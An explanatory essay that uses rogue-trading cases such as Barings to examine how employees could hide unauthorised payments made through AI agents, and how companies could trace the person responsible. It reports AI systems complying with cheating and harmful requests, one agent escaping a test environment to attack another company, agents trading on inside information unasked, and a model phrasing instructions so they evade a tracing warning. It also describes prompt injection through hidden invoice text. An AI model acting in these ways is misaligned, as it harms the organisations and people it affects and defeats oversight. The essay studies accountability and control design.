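# AI agents and hidden responsibility: what rogue trading teaches about unauthorised acts done through software

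## Rogue trading, AI agents and attribution explained

Rogue trading is taking positions beyond one's authority at a financial firm and hiding them from the firm. A position is whatever a trader has bought or sold and not yet closed out, so its value moves with the market. According to London Business School's *The growing threat of rogue trading*, it usually begins when a trader exceeds a limit and prices move the wrong way. The trader enlarges the position to win the money back, and then has to misreport it. Two of the best-known rogue traders, Nick Leeson and Jérôme Kerviel, made no personal profit from their hidden trades.

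An AI agent is software that runs on a language model and takes actions through tools, such as payments, messages or code, towards a goal someone has set. When an employee acts through an agent, the company's records may show only the agent's account. Someone then has to establish, with evidence, which person is behind the act, a process called attribution. Banks have long dealt with a related problem, staff who use the firm's own systems to make unauthorised acts look ordinary, and four cases stand out.

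| Bank | Person | Year | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barings | Nick Leeson | 1995 | £827 million when it failed |
| Allfirst | John Rusnak | 2002 | $691 million |
| Société Générale | Jérôme Kerviel | 2008 | €4.9 billion |
| UBS | Kweku Adoboli | 2011 | $2.3 billion |

The Barings loss kept growing after the bank failed. In its summary of the official British inquiry, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) puts the total at £927 million, including the cost of closing the remaining positions. At the end of 1994, two months before the collapse, the hidden loss was a little over £200 million and group capital was about £350 million, so Barings might have survived if anyone had found the loss then.

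### The life of a trade

The steps an honest trade goes through at a bank show what these traders had to get past. The US Federal Reserve's handbook for its bank examiners, the *Trading and Capital-Markets Activities Manual* (1998), sets out those steps. The telexes and handwritten tickets it describes are outdated, but banks still divide the work in the same way.

Suppose a trader in a bank's front office, where the trading takes place, wants to buy 10 million euros with dollars. The trader first checks that the purchase is within the bank's limits on how much the other party may owe it and how much the trader may trade. Then the trader asks another bank for a price, normally without revealing whether they want to buy or sell, and accepts an offer of 1.10 dollars per euro. The conversation takes seconds and commits both banks. The trader's bank now owes 11 million dollars and expects 10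 million euros in return.

The next step is booking, which means entering the trade in the bank's records. The trader fills in a ticket or a screen with the date and time, the other party, the amount, the rate and the settlement date. Staff in the back office, who confirm, settle and record trades, verify the entry before the bank accepts it as final. After that, the trader's only task is to check daily positions against the back office's records. The Global Foreign Exchange Committee's *FX Global Code*, a voluntary code that central banks and market firms maintain together, encourages firms to send trade data from the front office to the back office automatically, over a link where nobody can change or delete it.

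Until a trade is confirmed, every detail of it in the bank's records comes from the trader. To confirm it, the back office and the other bank send each other a statement of the terms. Each statement should go to a department outside the trading room. Back-office staff compare the two line by line and independently investigate any significant difference. The bank keeps the trader away from the incoming confirmation because a trader who could make it disappear could hold a position that nobody else in the bank knew about. The code also asks firms to chase confirmations that match no trade in their books, and to tell senior management how many deals remain unconfirmed and for how long.

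On the settlement date, the back office checks the payment against the contract, pays out the 11 million dollars and takes in the 10 million euros. Under the code, the people who enter and maintain the account details for these payments should not be involved in trading or sales, and ideally not in settling trades either.

Reconciliation means comparing two independent records of the same activity, and a mismatch is called a break. For the euro trade, the back office would compare the trader's position sheet with the general ledger, the bank's master set of accounts. It would also compare the cash it expected with the statement from the bank that holds its euros. Whoever does this should not have entered the trade and should not process transactions through those accounts. Breaks go into a log for a senior operations officer to review.

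Meanwhile, the position gains or loses value. If the euro slips to 1.08 dollars, the 10 million euros are worth 10.8 million dollars and the bank has lost 200,000. Many banks have a middle office, whose staff monitor risk and results independently of the traders. The middle office needs to get the 1.08 price from an outside source. If it used a price of 1.10 supplied by the trader, its report would not show the loss. Anyone can look up the euro's price in dollars, but an option that a bank has tailored to one customer may have no market price. The Federal Reserve warns its examiners that such instruments leave more room for error and abuse.

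The general principle is segregation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can carry out an act, record it and check it. Under the manual, traders should not sign confirmations, reconcile records, clear transactions or control the payment of margin, the cash that an exchange requires as cover for possible losses. Much of the everyday use of this arrangement is in catching honest mistakes. It also makes fraud harder by increasing the number of people a trader would have to deceive or recruit. An invented trade has no genuine confirmation and no cash behind it, and different people check for each. Separate job titles alone do not achieve this, so London Business School wants banks to divide access to their computer systems in the same way.

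### The three lines of defence

Banks apply segregation of duties to each trade and a scheme called the three lines of defence to the firm as a whole. In its guidelines, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee of bank supervisors, asks every bank to apply the scheme in proportion to its business.

The first line is business and operations, which includes the traders, their managers and the back office. They create the risk and run the daily checks on it. The second line is risk and finance, which set limits, monitor whether traders keep to them and calculate profits and losses independently. The third is internal audit, which tests whether everyone else's controls work. The back office is in an awkward position because it checks the traders but belongs to the same line as they do. In a small subsidiary, both may also answer to the same boss, as they did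 to Leeson at Barings' Singapore subsidiary.

The Federal Reserve's *Overview of Risk Management in Trading Activities*, the manual's opening chapter on the subject, outlines what risk and finance staff should be able to do. A trader who wants to exceed a limit must get at least spoken approval from a senior manager outside trading, and written approval has to go on file. Risk managers report through a chain of command fully separate from the trading groups. Examiners also look at how the bank pays its risk staff, in case a bonus gives them a reason to overlook problems. Auditors should rebuild the summary figures in management reports from the underlying positions, which is a much stricter test than reading the reports.

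Banks have found the scheme easier to adopt than to carry out. The Basel Committee issued its principles on operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, in 2003 and revised them in 2011. When it reviewed progress in 2014, it found that banks had not adequately implemented several of them. The three lines of defence were among the weak areas, particularly the division of roles. The current version of the principles is *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021). AI has since raised the question of roles again. *Risk Live Europe 2026* (2026), a collection of conference reports from the trade publication Risk.net, says that bank staff who manage models expect the first line to take charge of testing AI models and want to be involved while developers are still building them.

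### How an AI agent acts

An agent's act involves an instruction, a model, a set of tools and a credential. If an employee in an accounts department types a request to pay three overdue invoices, that request is the instruction and the employee is the instructing person. The operator is the company that deploys the agent and controls its instructions, tools and credentials.

A program called the harness passes the request to a language model, along with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches for invoices and one that submits payments. The model produces only text. Here, its first output names the search tool and supplies a query. The harness runs the search, adds the results to the model's input and runs the model again. This time the model outputs a payment order, which the harness sends to the payment system. The loop continues until the model's output marks the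 job as done.

The payment system receives an order with a credential attached, which is a password, key or token belonging to an account. It checks whether the account is allowed to make the payment. If so, it makes the payment and automatically records the account's name in a log. The employee's typed request isn't sent with the order unless someone has designed the system to include it.

Operators may run an agent under the employee's own login, an account set aside for the agent alone, or a service account, which belongs to a program and can carry many people's requests. According to Cerbos' *AI is turning weak permission management into systemic banking risk*, agents in banks often work through service accounts and internal interfaces, using authority that employees or customers have delegated to them. Cerbos sells permission software, so it may overstate the problem, but service accounts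 are a fairly common way to connect programs.

A shared account would matter less if agents did only one thing at a time. The EFR, an association of large European banks and insurers, attributes the security risks specific to agents to their autonomy, use of several tools, lasting memory and ability to work through many steps. The memory and the many steps seem to make attribution hardest. One sentence from an employee can lead to dozens of acts over several hours, most of which the employee never specified. A sentence from last month, still in the agent's memory, can affect what the agent does today.

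### The agent as rogue trader

People have compared trading software with rogue traders for years. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, in which US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, London Business School predicted that a high-frequency trading program would cause the next multi-billion-dollar rogue trading scandal. But a person caused the loss that came to light at UBS in 2011.

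The fullest comparison with AI agents comes from Q McCallum, in a blog post that the technology publisher O'Reilly republished. McCallum argues that companies will give agents broad reach and little oversight, much as banks did with their rogue traders, and that damage will build up unseen. McCallum coined the name Rogue Operator Threat for this danger, where "operator" means the automated system, not the company that deploys it. For example, an agent could fill a database with nonexistent sales orders that go unnoticed until a budget review or an investor's inspection forces someone to check them. Agents will also work in every industry, whereas rogue traders were confined to investment banks. However, the sales example is hypothetical, and the real incidents McCallum mentions, in which agents deleted emails and wiped a live database, came to light at once.

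McCallum's remedies also come from the trading floor. The agent would need human approval to place more than a set number of orders an hour, and people would cross-check its work. Banks also make traders take holidays, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when the trader is away. McCallum's equivalent is to wipe the agent's memory from time to time or swap in a new agent, which makes sense if the problem lies in the agent.

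Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk-software company CompatibL, went further at Risk Live Europe in London in the summer of 2026. He told banks to watch the most advanced AI models as closely as they watch for rogue traders, fraudsters and hackers, Risk.net reported in *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant*. McCallum's agent may only be making mistakes that nobody catches, whereas Sokol's is an adversary that lies, hides its behaviour and obstructs the people policing it.

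In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, published in October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argued more broadly that companies should treat advanced models as insider risks. This is "not because they are necessarily malicious", but because any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or fall under an attacker's control. Nadella never mentions rogue traders. The essay recommends separating the model from the harness that runs it and from the set of actions open to it, and placing the controls outside the model. Every meaningful action should leave evidence that people can read and nobody can tamper with. No single model should control both what a system does and the evidence used to judge it, which amounts to segregation of duties, though Nadella does not use the term. *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026)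 reports that Nadella repeated the argument to a bank audience in Sydney in November, calling for each agent to have its own identity, permissions and audit trail, as an employee does.

McCallum, Sokol and Nadella all treat the agent as the rogue trader. A different problem arises when a person uses an agent to do something the person isn't authorised to do. Here, an act is unauthorised if it falls outside the limits the organisation set for the person who caused it, even if the agent's account allows it. Suppose an employee may approve payments of up to £5,000 and can use an agent whose account can pay up to £50,000. If the employee has the agent pay £40,000, the payment is unauthorised because it exceeds the employee's limit, even though it is within the agent's.

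Some of the proposed safeguards are less effective when an employee is the source of the trouble. Replacing the agent does little if the same employee instructs its successor. Nadella wants an authorised person always to be able to stop a model mid-task, but that person may be the one who started the task. An audit trail for each agent helps only if it identifies whoever gave the instruction.

The banking cases are a better guide to this problem because a person did the hiding in each of them, but they fit it imperfectly. Barings knew who traded in Singapore but not the true size of the positions. With an agent, the records may show the act but not the person behind it. McCallum's invented sales orders would look the same in the database whether the agent had produced them through some fault or an employee had asked for them. To tell which, an investigator would need the instruction and a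 reliable link from it to a person.

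## How acting through an agent can hide the person responsible

Suppose the employee with the £5,000 limit is a department manager, and a dozen managers share the agent that pays suppliers. All its payments go out through one account, which can pay up to £50,000. The manager tells the agent to pay a building contractor £40,000, knowing this is over the £5,000 limit. The ledger entry lists "payments-agent" as the payer and doesn't mention the manager.

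Three other events could have produced the same line.

| What happened | What the manager typed | Why £40,000 went out |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised act | A request to pay the contractor £40,000 | The manager wanted it paid and knew the limit |
| Agent misbehaved unasked | A request to pay the small invoices due this week | The agent paid a large one as well |
| Outsider hijacked the agent | A request to process the morning's invoices | One invoice contained hidden text ordering the payment |
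| Honest mistake | A request to pay the contractor £40,000 | The manager meant £4,000 and typed an extra zero |

An investigator who had the manager's request and the documents the agent read could probably recognise the misbehaving agent and the one hijacked through the invoice, a trick security researchers call prompt injection. The honest mistake is harder to recognise because the request reads the same as the dishonest one. The investigator would have to find out what the manager knew and did next. A manager who reports the extra zero on Friday morning is more likely to have made an honest mistake than one who relabels the invoice. The cases can also overlap. For example, a manager who has noticed that the agent sometimes ignores limits could give it a large invoice and wait for it to do so again.

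All four events would have produced the same ledger entry, so the entry alone does not help to establish which one occurred. If past experience suggests that one in ten such payments is deliberate, the estimate is still one in ten after reading the entry.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty from an outside victim's point of view. In its examples, an agent told to reduce cancellations finds that guilt-laden messages work and ends up harassing customers. A badly configured agent overwhelms another company's system with requests for prices. A third reads a planted instruction on a web page and starts sending out data, and a fourth runs romance scams because its operator wants it to. In each case, the victims can see the harm but can't tell whose agent caused it. The company in the payment example knows the agent is its own, but it still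 has to find the person responsible inside the company.

### From the payment back to the manager

To connect the payment to the manager, an investigator has to establish the act, the credential, the agent run, the instruction, the person and the limit of authority. Each link depends on a record that someone had to decide to keep.

When a manager asks an AI agent to make a payment, the ledger and the bank statement show the same amount, time and payee, so nobody doubts that the payment happened. But neither record shows that the manager requested it unless the system automatically fills in a "requested by" field for each payment.

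The next piece of evidence is the credential sent with the payment order. If the agent had used the manager's own login, or a temporary key that the company issued for the manager's session, the manager's name would appear in the payment system's log. But the order came through a shared account, so the log can at best narrow the search to the dozen people who can use the agent. It doesn't prove that the agent made the payment, since anyone with a copy of the account's key could have sent the order directly.

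An agent run is one pass through a job, from the request to the final output. A useful record of a run would show who started it, when, and which tools the agent used. If a run makes a payment, the payment would carry the run's reference number. Without that number, an investigator who finds that five managers had runs open at the time of the payment can't tell which run made it.

An agent's work is harder to trace when it starts other agents. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) begins with a story set in 2030. A homeowner taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up the internet connection. The assistant launches seventeen copies of itself, which call on agents from other companies, and one of the agents approves a route through a defence contractor's network. When the FBI arrives three months later, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody claims the one that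 gave the approval. The story is fiction, but a temporary program does normally leave behind only what someone chose to log. The paper uses the term "thin" identity for the connection that is missing here, between an AI's act and a human being, and compares it with the rules that require banks to identify their customers.

To show who gave the instruction, a log would have to store each message with its sender's name. It should also store the rest of the agent's input, such as invoices and notes in its memory from earlier jobs. Without the instruction, the investigator can't tell whether the manager ordered the payment or the agent went wrong. There may be no message from that Thursday, because the manager could have scheduled the job weeks earlier.

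Even a message sent under the manager's name may have been typed by somebody else. If colleagues know the password, or the manager leaves the computer unlocked, the manager can plausibly say that one of them typed the request. Sign-in records that include a fingerprint or a code from the manager's phone would make it less likely that somebody else was using the login.

A company can easily forget to record the manager's limit of authority because it has nothing to do with the agent. The company needs a register of who could approve what on the day of the payment, including any exceptions. Without one, an investigator could prove that the manager ordered the payment and still not know whether it was unauthorised. The manager might say that a director had agreed to a higher limit over the phone, which is one reason to keep written approvals on file, as the Federal Reserve wants banks to do.

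### Four claims about agents and misconduct

The example shows that an agent could hide an unauthorised act. It doesn't show that agents make such acts more common or harder to uncover than they were before. An argument for that would need four claims:

1. People misbehave more readily through a delegate than in person.
2. Agents carry out improper requests that a human assistant might refuse.
3. The records stop short of the person who made the request.
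4. People find it believable that the agent malfunctioned.

Missing records and a believable excuse would be enough for a dishonest manager to escape responsibility. How many managers will try this, and how many will complete a payment, depends on how willing people are to do it and how often agents comply.

### Misbehaving through a delegate

*Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010) reports three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired someone else to decide. Recipients got significantly less when a hired agent made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing.

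People may delegate because they expect less punishment. To test this, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, had groups of four participants divide 20 points. The first player could choose a fair split of 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave the first and second players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. Afterwards, one of the two players who stood to lose could give up a point to take up to seven points from the others.

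First players who chose the unfair split themselves lost an average of 4.27 points to punishment. If they left the choice to the second player, who then chose the unfair split, they lost only 1.31 points and the second player lost 3.96. The share of first players who delegated was 17% when nobody could punish anyone and 56% when punishment was possible. In a ten-round version, delegation rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five, so people seem to have learned that it benefited them. Delegating reduced first players' punishment even though the players who punished them knew they had delegated.

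Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used machines as the delegates. Their participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one US cent for every point they reported, so the most profitable lie was to report a six every time. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. Others had to delegate the reporting to a simple program, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

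| How people instructed the program | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it on | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave similar figures. The 15% figure may slightly overstate the cheating, because the researchers counted any setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. Still, people clearly cheated more when they didn't have to spell out the lie.

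A company's agent usually takes typed requests, and the results for these are less dramatic. When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, which is close to the figure for people who wrote explicit rules. As far as the researchers could tell, participants asked for no more cheating from machines than from human delegates. In a second task, which involved declaring income for tax, people wanted machines to declare slightly less of the income on average (82.9%) than human delegates (85.0%).

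A manager who already has a human assistant may not become much more dishonest when an agent replaces the assistant. The bigger change is for the many employees who have never had an assistant. They could previously misbehave only in person, and the experiments suggest that more of them will misbehave through a delegate. But the stakes in the experiments were tiny, at most 60 cents for ten rolls, and nobody risked losing a job.

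People can also delegate dishonesty without asking for it. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues let people choose a delegate after seeing each candidate's past reports. Participants preferred dishonest delegates, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Similarly, an employee can choose to route a payment through an agent known for ignoring limits, and no log will contain an improper request.

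### Carrying out an improper request

A human assistant can ask questions, refuse or later give evidence. Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale had a trading assistant who entered some of his trades. Replacing such an assistant with an AI agent matters only if people would refuse more often than the agent does.

In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, language models complied with requests for outright cheating more often than people did. The team gave the same written instructions to 975 people and four models. The people complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat, even though they earned money for following instructions. The models complied with about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2023 or 2024.

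The researchers then tried adding warnings. A general reminder about fairness and integrity had little effect on three of the four models in the die-roll task. A flat ban on misreporting the die, added to the end of the user's message, worked best. But a company can't easily write a separate ban for every improper request an employee might make.

Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Delegated Misalignment*, tested newer models on 49 harmful tasks, such as writing code to find personal data in a database. They first gave each model the task directly, then gave it to one copy of the model that could pass work to a second copy, which saw only what the first had written. Models both give and carry out the orders in this experiment, with no person in charge, so it is closer to a company where one agent plans a job and others do it.

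Adding the second copy made some models much more compliant. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully carried out 15 of the 49 tasks on its own and 38 as a pair. Qwen3-Max went from 7 to 31, and GPT-5 from 11 to 18. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 to 2, and Kimi-K2.5 also dropped slightly. A company therefore can't infer how a chain of agents will behave from how the model behaves alone.

Both sets of experiments used requests that were openly dishonest or harmful. A request to pay a contractor £40,000 looks routine, and it is improper only because it exceeds the manager's £5,000 limit. A clerk might well know about that limit, but an agent has no reason to refuse unless the limit is in its input or the payment system enforces it. For ordinary business acts like this one, the agent's lack of information is probably a bigger problem than its willingness to do harm.

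### Where the records stop

Beyond what Cerbos reports about service accounts in banks, there is little evidence on how many companies keep records that don't identify the person responsible. Chocron and colleagues give a more general reason to expect gaps. They consider agents "not inherently more anonymous than humans", because agents use many of the same networks and accounts, but different parties hold different pieces of the evidence. A victim can see what the agent did. The vendor, meaning the company that hosts the language model, can see the model's inputs and outputs and which customer account paid for them. Neither can match its evidence to the other's without help.

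In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began reconstructing it, while OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. According to Chocron and colleagues, the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI as the agent's vendor from the attack traffic.

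Records can be similarly split within one company. The finance department has the payment log and the register of limits, the IT department has the records of agent runs, and the vendor may have the only full copy of the conversation. The account with the vendor may well be in the company's name too, so finding it identifies only the company. Some methods for connecting these records work well, but someone has to have set them up beforehand.

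### Blaming the agent

If the records don't include the manager's instruction, the manager can say that the agent made the payment by itself. Agents sometimes do things nobody asked for, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Köbis and colleagues also cite research in which language-model agents pursuing profit traded on inside information without being told to. An investigator who hasn't seen the instruction therefore can't rule out the manager's excuse.

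Experiments disagree about whether people will go easier on the manager. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) is the closest test of whether delegating to a machine reduces blame. Its 149 participants at a German university solved logic puzzles, then chose whether to rely on their own answers or on a delegate's. The answers determined someone else's pay, and that person could reward or punish the choice. When a bad result came from the participant's own work, the average reward was 8.53 units of the experiment's currency (ten units were worth one euro). When it came from a machine delegate, the average was 12.96. Using a human delegate brought no such benefit, with average rewards of 7.29 and 8.26.

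This is weak evidence. The gain was about 44 cents and only just reached statistical significance. The researchers tested the human and machine groups separately, report no direct test of the difference between them, and call for others to repeat the work. The bad results were also honest failures at a puzzle, which people may forgive more easily than misconduct. Participants didn't try to exploit the effect either, as 56% delegated to the machine and 46% to another person, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

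Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment suggests that delegating to a device shifts much less blame than delegating to a person. In one version, the first player could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of choosing the unfair split. When it did, the first player lost 2.98 points, compared with 4.64 for choosing the unfair split directly. Oexl and Grossman (2013) found that people who chose selfishly through an intermediary were punished less even when the intermediary had no power to make the outcome fair. The intermediary took more of the punishment if it chose between two unfair outcomes, but not if it only started a random draw. An AI agent falls somewhere between a person and a die, and how much blame it attracts may depend on which it seems to resemble more. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see something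 like a human mind in it, and warned that this could make AI a scapegoat.

Other research suggests that the manager could be blamed more. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies about mistakes in bank lending, such as discrimination against applicants, where it was unclear which of two team members was at fault. People put 7 to 14 points more responsibility on the human, on a 100-point scale, when the other member was an AI than when it was another human. This held even when they imagined being that human themselves. The researchers attribute the difference to people seeing an AI as having little freedom to act otherwise. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, an experiment in four countries, British participants also blamed people more for harmful text if those people had used a language model to write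 it.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) may explain part of the disagreement. Carro and Lagnado told about 160 people that an AI had hacked bank accounts to make money, and varied how much the user had asked for. Participants then rated how much blame the user and the AI deserved, from 0 to 100.

| What the user asked for | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
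|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money, without saying how | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither; the AI chose the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The user's instructions changed how much people blamed the user by 37 points. Once the user had left the method open, whether the user had set the goal made almost no further difference. In a further experiment, people saw the user as less of a cause when the story included the AI's developer, but they did not see the AI as less of one. The manager could therefore try to shift blame to the developer.

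The participants in this study knew what the user had typed. If the instruction has been lost, an investigator can't know what it said, and the manager has a strong motive to claim that it was harmless. That excuse is believable largely because the record is missing. If the company can produce a request to pay the contractor £40,000, the manager can hardly blame the agent for paying it.

These experiments measured how people divide blame once they know the story, or know that part of it is unclear. None asked people to judge whether somebody blaming an AI was telling the truth. Being blamed is also different from having to pay. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines how shares of fault change when mock jurors can no longer assign any to the AI. Whether the manager's excuse would work as a legal defence is a separate question.

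### When agents leave better records

There is a good case for the opposite view, that a dishonest manager should avoid agents. If the manager had instead pressed a clerk to make the payment, privately and in conversation, there would be no record of it, and the clerk might forget the conversation, deny it or be too frightened to repeat it. An agent can act only on instructions that exist as data, and every document it reads and every tool call it makes must exist as data too. Köbis and colleagues themselves note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people.

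The manager would also struggle to alter some of that evidence. For their tracing method, Chocron and colleagues assume that vendors keep a log of every call to the model for a limited time, including the input, output, time, session and account. An employee of the customer has no obvious way to edit the vendor's copy. An investigator can also test the manager's excuse by giving the same agent the same input a hundred times and counting how often it pays £40,000 to a contractor unasked, which isn't possible with a human clerk. The result wouldn't be conclusive, since a fault that appears once in ten thousand runs would probably not show up, but it would be much better than comparing two people's memories.

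If employees know all this, the records might deter them. Among these experiments, the only direct evidence comes from language models. Ying and colleagues tested two models, using one copy of each to plan tasks and a second copy to carry them out. They told the planning copy that someone would log the second copy's every act, trace it back and hold the planning copy responsible. After this warning, the share of tasks that the pair fully carried out fell from 77.55% to 22.45% with DeepSeek-V3.2, but rose from 36.73% to 53.06% with GPT-5. They suggest that GPT-5 responded by writing cleaner-looking instructions, which the second copy was more likely to carry out. Managers, unlike models, have a salary and a reputation to lose, but people also choose their words with care when they expect someone to read their messages.

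An agent's records can identify the person responsible only under certain conditions. Someone has to store the instruction along with everything else the agent read, or the investigator can't rule out that the agent was hijacked. The company has to tie the instruction to one person's login and preserve that link through every agent in the chain to the payment. The manager must not be able to change or delete the log, directly or through the agent. The log also has to be kept until the payment is discovered, so a vendor's copy that is deleted after a month is useless if the payment comes to light at the end of the year. Finally, the employee has to use the company's agent, because one that runs on a private computer may leave the company with no log at all.

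Meeting these conditions is mostly a matter of engineering, and a company that did so would know far more about its agents' payments than it did about its clerks' conversations. The conditions help least when the request is vague. If the manager typed "please get the contractor sorted out before the weekend" and the agent paid £40,000, a perfect log would show who made the request, when they made it and every step the agent took. The investigator would still have to work out what the manager expected to happen.

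## Segregation of duties and its failure at Barings and Allfirst

A complete log of a payment is of little use if only the manager who ordered the payment reads it. Banks try to avoid this through segregation of duties, in which different people start, carry out, record and check an act.

| Duty | A trade at a bank | A payment to a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A trader decides to buy, within a limit that others have set | A manager asks for the payment |
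| Carry out | The trader agrees a price, and the back office later pays | A clerk sends the money |
| Record | The trader enters the trade, and the back office verifies the entry | A bookkeeper enters the payment in the ledger |
| Check | The back office compares the entry with the other bank's confirmation, and the middle office values the position | Someone else compares the ledger with the bank statement and the invoice |

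Few organisations can spare four people for every act, so it matters which duties they combine. A person who starts and carries out a payment can send money improperly, but the payment will still appear in somebody else's ledger. If the same person also keeps the ledger, they can describe the payment falsely, though a colleague with the invoice and the bank statement may notice. If they do the checking too, nobody else has a reason to look. Traders start a trade and commit the bank to it in the same phone call, so a bank depends heavily on having other people record and check the trade.

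Duties are separated on paper when different people hold the four jobs. For the separation to be real, the checker also has to do the check, using information that the person being checked doesn't control, and has to be able to report a problem to someone who doesn't depend on that person's results. The Institute of Internal Auditors Australia draws a similar lesson from Barings, that a firm needs some way to monitor whether its controls work. Barings' Singapore subsidiary didn't separate the jobs even on paper, whereas Allfirst did but its checks still failed.

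### Leeson's two jobs at Barings

Barings Futures Singapore traded futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Nick Leeson joined it in 1992 as general manager and head trader. He was supposed to carry out clients' orders and otherwise do only what Barings called switching. Futures on Japan's Nikkei 225 share index traded in both Osaka and Singapore, sometimes at slightly different prices, and Leeson could buy the cheaper contract and sell the more expensive one. Every purchase had a matching sale, so Barings could lose little whichever way the index moved.

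Leeson also ran the back office. According to *Not Just One Man*, an account of the collapse that draws on the official inquiry, he had the final say on payments, confirmations, reconciliations, accounting entries and reports of positions. The account compares this to letting a cashier bank the day's takings without anyone else checking the amount against the till receipts.

In July 1992, Leeson's office set up an account numbered 88888. The subsidiary's system treated it as an error account, which temporarily holds trades with mismatched details until someone investigates them. The exchange's system treated it as a client account belonging to Barings in London. At Leeson's request, a systems consultant removed the account from the daily reports that Singapore sent to London, and it stayed out of them until the bank failed. Maitland Chambers' *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand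 (2003)*, a barristers' summary of a later court case, describes how Leeson booked unauthorised trades to the account, moved unmatched positions into it at the end of the day, and charged losses to it so that his authorised trades looked more profitable.

The last of these required Leeson's control of both trading and settlement. On 23 January 1995, he sold 3,000 Nikkei contracts from the switching account to account 88888 at the market price of 17,810. The settlement system, which his own staff kept, showed an average price of 18,815 for the same contracts. The difference gave the switching account a false profit of about 1.5 billion yen and left account 88888 with an equal loss. Anyone who compared the entries with the exchange's prices would have found a gap of 1,005 points, but Leeson was also responsible for signing off the reconciliations with the exchange.

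The figures in *Not Just One Man*, which come from the official inquiry, give an idea of how far the reports drifted from the truth:

| Period | Profit that Leeson reported | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £8.8 million | £21 million |
| 1994 | £28.5 million | £185 million |
| 1995, until the collapse | £18.6 million | £619 million |

Barings managers proposed to pay Nick Leeson a bonus of $720,000 for 1994. At one point, they acknowledged that his switching produced over 60% of the group's worldwide derivatives revenue, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia.

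#### What London could have seen

Leaving account 88888 out of the daily trading reports did not completely hide it from London, because Singapore also sent London a file on margin, the cash that covers possible losses, and that file included the account. Inspectors appointed by the Singapore government found that Baring Securities received details of the margin calls on all the Singapore trades every day, as Risk.net reported in *Baring Securities had full details of Leeson trades, says Singapore report*. According to The Independent, the inspectors also pointed out that senior managers who had been unaware of the account for about three years found it within hours of Leeson's disappearance.

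The cash transfers gave London another independent record. By the end of 1994, Barings' offices in London and Tokyo had sent Singapore $354 million, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months. From November, Singapore usually requested a round sum, split equally between clients' trades and the bank's own. Real margin calls on two unrelated sets of positions would hardly ever match. In February 1995, a settlements clerk from London discovered that the staff in Singapore knew the total they needed each day and made up the breakdown to fit. The group treasurer had noticed the equal split and distrusted it, but blamed bad bookkeeping.

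In July 1995, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kenneth Clarke, presented the findings of the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) to Parliament. He said that managers had not questioned why they were apparently lending clients more than £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, and that some information about the hidden account had reached London but nobody had analysed it (Hansard, 1995). Barings therefore had staff in London who were independent of Leeson and data that could have exposed him, but nobody there checked it.

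#### The audit and the exchange's letter

In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors called Leeson's control of both the front and back offices "an excessive concentration of powers" and warned that he could override the controls. They recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and with the bank. Simon Jones, a director of the Singapore subsidiary, told them that Leeson would stop performing these duties "with immediate effect", but Leeson never gave up any of them.

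The auditors had also wanted an experienced person to run the back office. Senior managers replied that there wasn't enough work for a full-time treasury and risk manager, and nobody in London checked whether Singapore had acted on the other recommendations. Documents written after the collapse and obtained by The Independent suggest that the head of the Singapore office didn't accept the need to take settlements away from Leeson until around the beginning of February 1995, the month Barings failed.

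By then, the Singapore International Monetary Exchange (SIMEX) had also raised concerns. On 11 January 1995, its head of audit and compliance wrote to Leeson's company about a margin shortfall in account 88888 and complained that nobody there could explain it while Leeson was away. *Not Just One Man* puts the shortfall at about $116 million and The Independent at $100 million. The exchange didn't answer to Leeson, and its figures came from its own system. But Jones let Leeson draft the reply, and the heads of operations in London received no copy of the letter. According to the Los Angeles Times (1995), Barings executives separately met SIMEX officials who were worried about the size of the risk, and reportedly assured them that the company had enough credit.

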